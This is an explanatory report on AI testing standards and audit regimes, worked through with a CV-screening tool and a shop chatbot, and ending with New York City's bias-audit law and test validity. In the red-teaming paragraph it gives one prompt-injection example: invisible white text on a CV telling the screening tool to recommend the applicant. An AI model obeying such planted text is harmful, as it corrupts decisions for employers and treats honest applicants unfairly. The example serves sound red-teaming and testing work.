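- The *F1 score* combines precision and recall: 2 × (0.625 × 0.75) ÷ (0.625 + 0.75) = 0.68.

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to explain to a board and can be the most misleading. Software that rejected every applicant would correctly reject all 800 unsuitable ones, giving it an accuracy of 80%, only six points below the real tool's, but a recall of zero.

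The employer can also change the figures without improving the tool. Many classifiers score each item and recommend those above a cut-off. If the employer lowers the cut-off, the tool might recommend 180 of the suitable applicants and 220 of the unsuitable ones. Recall would then rise from 75% to 90%, while precision would fall to 45% and accuracy to 76%. An employer may prefer the lower cut-off if it is short of staff, or the higher one if it is short of interviewers. A standard formula ensures that employers calculate recall in the same way, but each still has to decide how much recall it wants.

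The five totals do not show who the rejected applicants were. Suppose that 120 of the 200 suitable applicants were men and 80 were women, and that the tool recommended 100 of the men and 50 of the women at the original cut-off. Recall would be 83% for men and 62.5% for women. An employer that reported only the overall 75% would miss this difference.

### From a risk to a test

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, applies an older series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when experts are not ready to agree on a full standard. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as governing how an organisation manages AI and the 42119 series as the technical basis for testing it. SGS has a commercial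 interest in both, since it sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and testing aligned with the 42119 series.

TS 42119-2 uses *risk-based testing*, in which an organisation lists what could go wrong and chooses its tests based on that list. The older series already used this method. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (2019) picks out four steps in the older series' planning process that explicitly concern risk: understanding the context, identifying and analysing risks, finding ways to reduce them, and designing a test strategy.

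Suppose the employer worries that the CV tool will reject suitable applicants who have taken a career break, because few of the employer's past employees had taken one. TS 42119-2 divides an AI system into six areas, which the employer can use to locate the risk: the processes for developing and operating the system, its functions, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs. This risk starts in the data, which included few CVs with career breaks, and carries over into the model.

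The employer then estimates how likely the problem is and how serious it would be, and combines the two into a level of exposure. Career breaks are common among applicants and more common among women, so the tool could treat women unfairly and illegally. The exposure is therefore high, and the risk goes near the top of the list. The employer must then decide whether to test for it or use another option that TS 42119-2 allows, which is to accept the risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. Two employers with the same tool and the same list of risks can therefore both follow the document even if only one of them tests how the tool treats career breaks.

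If the employer does test, it next chooses a *test level*, the stage and part of the system to examine. Ordinary software testing covers small units of code first, then how they work together, then the whole system, and finally whether users accept it. TS 42119-2 adds two levels for AI, data quality testing and model testing, which usually come after the tests of individual units. The employer needs both for the career-break risk, because checking only the complete system might reveal that it rejects too many people with breaks without showing why.

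A *test type* concerns a particular quality. At the data level, the employer could test representativeness by comparing the share of CVs with a career break in the training data with the share among current applicants. If the shares are 4% and 20%, the tool has had few examples of such applicants to learn from. At the model level, the employer could test correctness and bias by measuring recall separately for people with and without breaks.

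The employer needs a *test design technique* to choose the CVs for this test. TS 42119-2 mentions one called *equivalence partitioning*, which divides possible inputs into groups that a system should handle in the same way, so that testers can draw examples from each. The employer might distinguish no break, a break of up to two years and a longer break for each of four types of warehouse job, which makes 12 groups. Another technique, *boundary value analysis*, focuses on inputs at the boundaries between groups, such as breaks of 24 and 25 months, because software often goes wrong there.

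Finally, a *coverage measure* shows how much of the test plan was carried out. If the employer's test CVs come from 9 of the 12 groups, its coverage is 75%. Twelve CVs, one from each group, would give 100% coverage even if the tool got every one of them wrong. Measuring the failure rate takes far more cases. If recall is about 75%, the employer needs roughly 290 suitable applicants in a group to estimate that group's recall to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

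Testers also need to know the right answer, which nobody knows for many AI systems. Engineers call this the *test oracle problem*. The employer uses recruiters' judgements of past applicants as the right answers, which TS 42119-2 would call *ground truth*. TS 42119-2 notes in its definition that such labels do not always match the real world. If the recruiters undervalued people with career breaks, a tool that copied their prejudice would score well.

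ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11*, a 2020 forerunner of TS 42119-2, lists several techniques for such cases. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. The employer could change only the name on a CV and check that the recommendation stays the same, without knowing whether the applicant is suitable. In *back-to-back testing*, the employer could run the old and new versions of the tool on the same CVs and examine every case where the recommendations differ. The document also includes coverage measures for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate.

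TS 42119-2 requires organisations to follow the older series in both testing and test documentation. The employer would then have a test plan, records of each test and a report on the results. The document also calls for repeating the initial model tests periodically while a system is in use, which would give the employer results to compare over time.

### The rest of the testing series

Other parts of the 42119 series are still in preparation. Part 3 covers *verification and validation analysis*, which consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has some property. For a simple version of the CV tool, an engineer might prove that an extra year of experience can never lower an applicant's score. Simulation mainly concerns systems that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars, so it is of little use to the employer.

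The ISO/IEC (2025) draft of part 3 includes statistical analysis, benchmarking and checks of *calibration* in evaluation. Calibration is how well a system's confidence matches its results. If the CV tool gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of being suitable and only 60 are, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. This matters to recruiters who use the score to decide which recommendations to check.

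National bodies voted on a final draft of Part 3 between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second version for formal approval on 6 February 2026. The text on sale in August 2026 was still a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026).

Part 7 will give guidance on *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red team might hide a sentence in white text on a CV, invisible to recruiters, instructing the tool to recommend the applicant. ISO/IEC's scope for part 7 covers choosing objectives and lines of attack, planning and carrying out the exercise, and reporting the findings. The project joined the committee's work programme on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage with several votes to come.

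Part 8 covers generative AI systems that receive text and produce text. It would not apply to the CV tool if it only sorts applicants, but it would if the employer used a language model to summarise each CV or a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. In the press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (20 April 2026), the Singaporean government agencies IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced that their country had proposed part 8. They expect it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. SGS had already listed the project as under development in January. In June 2026 ISO/IEC recorded that a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was officially at the same early stage as part 7.

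The proposal behind part 8 is less ambitious than the press release. ISO/IEC describes a qualitative specification that sets out what testers should cover and how they should approach it, without technical details such as a minimum number of prompts. Two companies could both follow such a specification even if one asked its chatbot 50 questions and the other asked 50,000. The red teaming it covers is limited to attacks through prompts, which excludes *data poisoning*, where an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from.

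### Two drafts from the United States

NIST is working on a broader document about TEVV, the US government's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The document is one of NIST's "zero drafts", early texts that the agency writes with public input and then hands to standards committees. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a framework to help organisations design their own approach to TEVV. It rules out detailed technical requirements because the field is changing too quickly to standardise them. NIST plans to submit the draft to the US committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. After that, NIST would have no more influence over the text than any other contributor.

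A year later, the TEVV text was still an outline. NIST states on its project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, that the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". By then, a companion document on how to describe models and datasets to the public had reached a full public draft.

NIST's outline is most useful for its definitions, which also support Chesterman's complaint that the standards bodies share no common language. NIST uses *evaluation* as the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method of evaluating. In the ISO/IEC draft of part 3, verification and validation are the general terms, and evaluation is a form of analysis that complements testing but is not part of it. The two documents therefore differ even on what counts as testing. If the employer scores its tool on 1,000 labelled CVs from a public benchmark, that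 is testing under NIST's definitions but evaluation under the part 3 draft.

In the outline, NIST also warns that TEVV results usually hold only for a limited time, because a system or its surroundings may change, and that many findings will be probabilities. It adds that a component that works well in one evaluation may perform differently once people use it in practice. The employer could get good results on past CVs and poorer ones after applicants start using chatbots to write their applications.

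A second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), sets out a way to build an assessment. NIST published it on 7 August and accepted comments until 6 October. Under the framework, an organisation tests AI systems through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the CV tool, they might work as follows:

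1. *Articulate and organize.* The employer states what it wants to know, for example whether the tool helps recruiters find suitable people without putting women at a disadvantage.
2. *Define and construct.* It breaks the idea of equal treatment into Blocks it can measure, such as recall for men and for women, and how often recruiters overrule the tool for each group. It plans two Events, a run on past applications and a month's trial with recruiters. Its Tools are a scoring program and a questionnaire.
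3. *Apply and measure.* Staff hold both Events and collect the data.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* The employer compares the results and asks what they justify. The run on past CVs may show equal recall, while in the trial recruiters overrule the tool's positive recommendations more often for women. The tool would then have passed a test of its own correctness, but women would still be at a disadvantage in the process as a whole.

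Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. He has seen organisations become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also points to the draft's discussion of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the employer rewarded its software team for recall alone, the team could reach 100% by recommending everyone. To guard against this, NIST recommends combining several methods and testing in real conditions.

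That flexibility suits an employer trying to understand one tool, but it makes a shared measure harder to obtain. Two employers may carry out the four stages carefully and finish with different Blocks, so they would have no common results to compare.

### European standards and the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include tools for filtering job applications. An employer that builds such a tool and uses it under its own name counts as a *provider* and has the most extensive obligations. Under Article 17, a provider will need a quality management system that covers, among other things, how it tests the tool before, during and after development, how it manages data and risks, and how it reports serious incidents.

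These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending law appeared on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, which include the CV tool
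- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

EU lawmakers delayed the high-risk requirements partly so that companies would first have the necessary standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The delay does not apply to the transparency obligations of providers whose systems deal directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. If the employer offers applicants a chatbot, it must already make clear that they are talking to a machine. Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate rule on marking AI-generated content.

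The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act. The first, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 mandates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to every sector, and companion standards will cover risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects.

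CEN-CENELEC calls EN 18286 the first *harmonised* standard for the AI Act. Such a standard gains its full legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor, noted in a later update to its guide that the Commission had not yet cited the published standard, so this presumption did not apply. The employer could already use EN 18286 to organise its work, but would still have to make its own case that it met Article 17.

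A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough either. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Europe wrote its own standard because the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that the international one was not fully aligned with the AI Act. Annexes to the European draft match its structure to ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified employer could reuse much of its paperwork. Smith also reports that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act's obligations. ISO/IEC 25059 instead defines quality by characteristics such as correctness and robustness. An employer could therefore improve its "quality" in the draft's sense by completing missing documents, without changing how often the tool rejects suitable people.

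### The documents side by side

In the table below, a document fixes a metric if everyone who follows it must report the same measure. It fixes an acceptance threshold if it states the result at which a system is good enough to release or keep in use.

| Document | What it governs | Fixes a metric? | Fixes an acceptance threshold? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | No | No | Published in December 2023; organisations can obtain certificates |
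| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | No | No | Published in January 2023; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | The characteristics of a good AI product | No | No | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | How to measure classification performance | Defines several; the user chooses | No | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | How to plan, carry out and document tests | Describes coverage measures; the user chooses | No | Published in November 2025 |
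| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Describes calibration measures; the user chooses | No | Second final draft, registered in February 2026 and still unpublished in August |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | None in its stated scope | None in its stated scope | In preparation since April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessing generative text systems | None planned | None planned | Early working draft in June 2026 |
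| NIST zero draft on TEVV | Concepts and terms for evaluating AI | No | No | Outline only at the end of July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | How to design an assessment | No; the user defines the Blocks | No | Public draft; comments closed on 6 October 2026 |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management under the EU AI Act | No | No | Published in July 2026; at first without the citation that gives it full legal effect |

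## What the standards leave undecided

An organisation that follows all the documents in the table above still has to decide how many failures to accept, whether to track what happens to people after a system is released, how to check the systems it buys, when to test again and who should do the testing. These decisions affect whether its results can show that a responsible AI programme works. New York City left several of them open when it made bias audits of hiring tools compulsory, and researchers and state auditors have since studied what employers did.

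### How many failures are acceptable

Suppose two shops follow the same testing standard, which lets each shop set its own acceptable error rate, and each asks its chatbot 1,000 questions. The first shop accepts an error rate of up to 1%, and its chatbot fails with 20 wrong answers. The second accepts up to 10%, and its chatbot passes with 80 wrong answers, four times as many. Anyone evaluating a programme therefore needs to know the error rate as well as whether the system passed.

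There are good reasons to let users choose the limit. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* points out that a medical transcription system must make fewer errors than one that takes meeting notes, and that a chatbot for a company's own staff probably needs less protection against malicious prompts than a public one. (Partnership on AI is a nonprofit; Resaro, which led the writing, sells AI testing.)

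The acceptable error rate can vary greatly with the loss an error causes. Suppose a chatbot saves a shop $2 per conversation compared with human staff, and a wrong answer causes an average loss of $40. If the staff make no mistakes, the chatbot is worth using as long as fewer than 5% of conversations go wrong (2 ÷ 40). If a chatbot with the same saving gave advice on doses of medicine, and a wrong answer caused an average loss of $20,000, the limit would be 0.01%.

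The acceptable error rate also depends on whose losses the shop counts. If customers bear $30 of the $40, a shop that counts only its own $10 will accept an error rate of up to 20%. A standard could let organisations choose their own limit but require them to include customers' losses in the calculation. It could also require them to set the limit before they test, publish it with their reasons and record any later change.

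A standard could also specify how much evidence a pass requires. A chatbot that answers 100 questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. It would have to answer 299 without a mistake before the shop could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

Existing guidance covers some of this. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, tells teams to write down performance targets during planning, including the highest error rate they will accept. Resaro's method, the AI Solutions Quality Index, starts by defining what "good" means for a particular use. The company has applied it to a statistics chatbot, a legal research tool and a maritime surveillance system. Both approaches should make an organisation's limit easier to defend, but organisations can still choose very different limits.

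### What happens to people after release

A test of the CV tool shows how often its recommendations are right, but not what happens to the people it wrongly rejects. NIST observed in its 2024 plan for international work on AI standards (NIST AI 100-5) that relatively few projects of the main ISO/IEC committee on AI focused on measurement, and that none dealt with monitoring and measuring the societal outcomes of deployed systems. Lane (2026) repeats both observations in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST.

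The first claim is now less true, because the committee has since published part 2 of its testing series and drafted the part on evaluation. The second still fits the committee's documents described above. An organisation following them is expected to monitor its own system and sometimes to repeat its tests, but they do not specify a measure of what happens to the people affected.

Such a measure could reveal harm that every employer's own tests miss. Suppose ten employers use ten different CV tools, each of which wrongly rejects 25% of suitable applicants. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is about one in a million. If all ten employers use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 25%. In both cases, each employer would report a recall of 75%.

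Even within one company, some outcomes are hard to see. The employer finds out when the tool recommends an unsuitable applicant, because recruiters interview that person, but usually learns nothing more about the people it rejects. A programme that reduces wasted interviews will have visible results, while one that reduces wrongful rejections may appear to achieve nothing. The employer could detect wrongful rejections by sending a random tenth of rejected applicants to recruiters. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 760 people, 50 of them suitable, so recruiters would see 76 and should find about five suitable ones.

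Lane proposes a way to evaluate the standards themselves. Evaluators would write down how a standard is supposed to improve outcomes, take measurements before and after its introduction, and compare the organisations it affected with similar ones it did not. Her report outlines the method and leaves the details for later. She also notes that AI standards often arrive after the technology is on the market, which would make it harder to collect measurements from before the standard.

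### Systems bought from a supplier

A 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG found that outside suppliers' tools account for 55% of AI failures. This does not show that these tools fail more often than in-house ones, because that depends on how much companies use each kind. If outside tools handled 70% of the work, they would fail about half as often per use as in-house tools, but if they handled 40%, they would fail nearly twice as often.

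The finding suggests that a programme limited to in-house systems would overlook a large share of failures. A fifth of the organisations that used outside tools did not evaluate their risks. Of those that used seven evaluation methods, 51% found lapses, compared with 24% of those that used three, though the organisations using seven may also have had more tools to check. Because better detection raises the count, a company that extends its programme to bought-in tools should expect to record more failures at first.

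The methods BCG lists include contract clauses, audits of the supplier, internal product reviews, and adherence to regulations and standards. The shop cannot learn its chatbot's error rate from a clause in which the supplier promises to follow responsible AI principles. According to Partnership on AI and Resaro, buyers have typically seen a demonstration, a benchmark report and the seller's claims, but no independent evidence about the product. The benchmark score may not cover the whole system.

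The shop can obtain some evidence itself through *black-box testing*, in which testers examine a system's outputs without seeing how it works inside. It could:

- ask prepared questions and mark the answers against its own policy
- run metamorphic tests, for example by rewording a question or changing the customer's name
- test the complete chatbot, including the shop's own documents and filters
- audit a random sample of real conversations.

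Without access to the model and its training data, the shop cannot check whether the training data included the test questions. It will also struggle to work out why an answer is wrong, or whether a fault lies in the model or in something the supplier built around it.

The results apply only to the version the shop tested. Suppose the old model got 30 of 10,000 questions wrong and the supplier's new one gets 35 wrong. The total has hardly changed, but the new model may have corrected 20 of the old errors and introduced 25 new ones, some of them more expensive for customers. The shop will notice only if it kept the old answers and compares each one with the new answer.

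If the old version is still available, running both versions on the same questions would also show how much of any change in failures came from the supplier. A contract can require the supplier to announce changes, number its versions and keep the old one running for a few weeks. If the supplier refuses, the shop can run a fixed set of questions every night and investigate when unusually many answers change.

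Two efforts might improve buyers' position. NIST's draft on describing models and datasets could give them some of the information they lack. An earlier report in Partnership on AI and Resaro's series recommends that governments build assurance requirements into their purchasing.

### When a test result expires

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* advises public bodies to retest a model whenever it changes, whether through new data, a new release or changes to the software around it. It also recommends periodic checks and continuous monitoring for *agents*, AI systems that act with some independence, because they can change through their interactions. Departments may adapt this advice, so two of them could retest the same agent at very different intervals.

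An agent's test results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the shop allows its chatbot to issue refunds. The old test covered what the chatbot tells customers, but it didn't cover refunds, and the chatbot could now explain the policy correctly and then refund the wrong person. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it fails 5% of five-step tasks and 18% of twenty-step tasks.

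A standard could list the events that require a new test. For the shop, the list might look like this:

| Event | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes | The supplier releases a new model, or the shop rewrites the chatbot's instructions | The full set of questions, compared answer by answer |
| The system gains new powers | The chatbot may now issue refunds | The new actions, including attempts to misuse them |
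| The users change | The shop starts selling in another country | Questions typical of the new customers |
| Monitoring shows a problem | The monthly audit finds more than 5 failures per thousand conversations | The topics where the failures occurred |
| Time runs out | Four months pass without any other event | A new random sample of questions |

The shop can set the time limit from its own records. Suppose its failure rate is 3 per thousand, it accepts up to 5, and past audits show the rate rising by at most 0.5 a month. The result should then remain good enough for about four months. That calculation assumes gradual change, so the shop still needs the other events on the list.

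Scheduled tests also matter for evaluation. If the shop tests only after complaints rise, many of its results will come from unusually bad months. The next result will tend to look better even if nothing has improved, so the manager may wrongly credit the programme.

### Who does the testing

The people who know a system best are often those who built it, and they have reasons to want it to pass. An outsider may be more impartial but know less about the system and have less access to it. Another report in Partnership on AI and Resaro's series recommends that policymakers prioritise shared professional standards for AI assessors, including a description of the skills assessors need.

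*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors, designed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It defines an outsider as someone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department could meet that definition, even though the same company pays both the assessor and the team.

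The procedure tries to cover both how people built a system and how well it turned out. An assessor first identifies who was responsible at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after release. The assessor then interviews these people and, where possible, users and affected members of the public, and collects data, code, models and documents. Next, the assessor rates the process and outcome separately for every part of the work, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

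One part of the standards covers whether the system suits the organisation. The process is lagging if the team never considered how staff do the task today. The outcome is lagging if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. The outcome is basic if the system matches "some" existing best practices and intermediate if it matches "most", so two assessors could reasonably give different ratings.

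In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for systems that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The other three are for systems that fall short of basic expectations, meet them without evidence of best practice, or meet best practice. The separate grade for poor access stops an assessor from presenting missing evidence as a pass or a fail.

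Two members of the research team tried the procedure on a tool for labelling business documents, which a large private firm had already abandoned, and on a tool for allocating housing support, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that the firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and that the firm's team had not adequately consulted the intended users. A user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about its effects but said there was no way to get it.

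Kim and colleagues also interviewed two experts from large financial services companies, who thought the procedure would be useful after hearing a ten-minute presentation. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents needed to assess outcomes in either trial, so they mainly tested the part of the procedure that concerns process. They did not check whether either organisation improved afterwards. They say a real test would take several years and would involve assigning organisations at random and assessing them repeatedly.

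A cheaper first step would be to test the assessors. Organisers could have several assessors examine the same system, containing faults known only to the organisers, and compare how many each one finds. Something similar happened by accident in New York, where a city agency and state auditors reviewed the same companies' bias audits and reached very different results.

### New York City's bias audits

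New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

#### A metric without a passing score

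Auditors must report an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. For tools that select candidates, the formula is:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for the warehouse jobs, and the CV tool recommends 160 of the men and 80 of the women. The selection rates are 26.7% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US employment regulators use the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other limit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its answers to common questions that employers do not have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. Other laws against discrimination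 still apply.

An impact ratio also doesn't measure how often a tool fails. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for finding suitable people. An employer could therefore improve its ratio while making more mistakes.

New York City's rules give auditors considerable freedom over data. Auditors may use test data if an employer has too few past applicants for a "statistically significant" audit, but the city has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, according to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs*. Small samples can leave an audit's result uncertain. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for that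 ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might select women at a much lower rate than men or at a slightly higher one.

Missing data can also change the result. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.88. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool recommends 10 of them. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that when they considered the possible effect of missing data, tools could often fall below 0.8.

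Combining different jobs can hide a problem too. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as reported by Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Invented figures for men and women show one way this could happen:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75, for women |
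| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75, for women |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.80, for men |

Women do worse in both kinds of job. They do better in the combined figures because most of them applied for office jobs, where the tool selects a larger share of applicants. An employer that published only the last row would meet the four-fifths rule.

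#### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could say that its recruiters give equal weight to the CV tool and their own reading of each application, and conclude that it needs no audit, even though another employer with the same tool might need one.

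To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students examined 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. After checks and follow-up emails to the employers, the researchers found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices, including 11 with both.

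These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 14 did. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

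The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people at audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a poor result may have good reason to withhold it, because a published audit could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines, which can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year.

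Results are equally hard to follow over time, because the city does not appear to keep a public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours assembling 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend central collections, standard formats and rules for preserving old audits. These changes would make trends in the published ratios easier to see, but they would not show how many employers should have published an audit.

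#### Two reviews of the same companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

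The state's findings are potential violations, so the correct number may be lower than 17. Even so, the gap shows how much a count can depend on the reviewer. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Six months earlier, its commissioner had told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. In the same testimony, the commissioner said that DCWP had not received many complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

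The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants may also not know that a tool assessed them.

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to handle complaints better, check audits more thoroughly and consult technical experts. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance.

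The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits. But an employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.5 could still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing that number and notifying candidates.

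## Whether test results predict failures in use

A hiring tool could have a perfect impact ratio of 1 in New York City's bias audits while selecting 83% of suitable men and only 62.5% of suitable women. An employer who read the ratio as a measure of fairness would miss this difference.

Anyone who evaluates a responsible AI programme with tests runs the same risk. In the earlier example, the shop's chatbot got 50 of 10,000 prepared questions wrong before the programme and 30 after it. Whether customers also received 40% fewer wrong answers depends on what the test questions measure, whether they resemble the mix of questions customers ask, and how many the test includes.

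### What a test measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures its *construct*, the thing its users say it measures. Safety and fairness are constructs because, unlike a person's height, they cannot be measured directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Jacobs and Wallach showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets.

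A "safety" score can be just as narrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk. Their safety score depends on whether an agent breaks the airline's rules, for example by changing a booking without permission, refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. They state that they use "safety" narrowly and did not test resistance to attackers. An agent could therefore score well and still help someone write a fraudulent email, because the test includes no such request. Someone who saw only the score in a supplier's brochure would not know this.

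Even within its narrow meaning, the score combines two different things:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and a serious one a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.975, as one that commits serious violations in 2.5% of tasks. The researchers also report the frequency and severity of violations separately, which a buyer would need to tell these agents apart.

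Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim a test is used to support as well as on the test itself. They first ask whether the claim concerns a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a *construct*, which can only be measured indirectly. They then ask whether the test measured that same thing. The larger the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the more evidence the claim needs. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that an AI system can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

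Their framework uses five main forms of validity, which translate into questions about the shop's test.

| Form of validity | Question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the prepared questions cover sale items and late deliveries as well as ordinary returns? |
| Criterion | Do versions that score better on the test make fewer mistakes with customers? |
| Construct | If the shop calls the score "trustworthiness", does it reflect trustworthiness and nothing else? |
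| External | Does the result hold for customers who misspell words or write in another language? |
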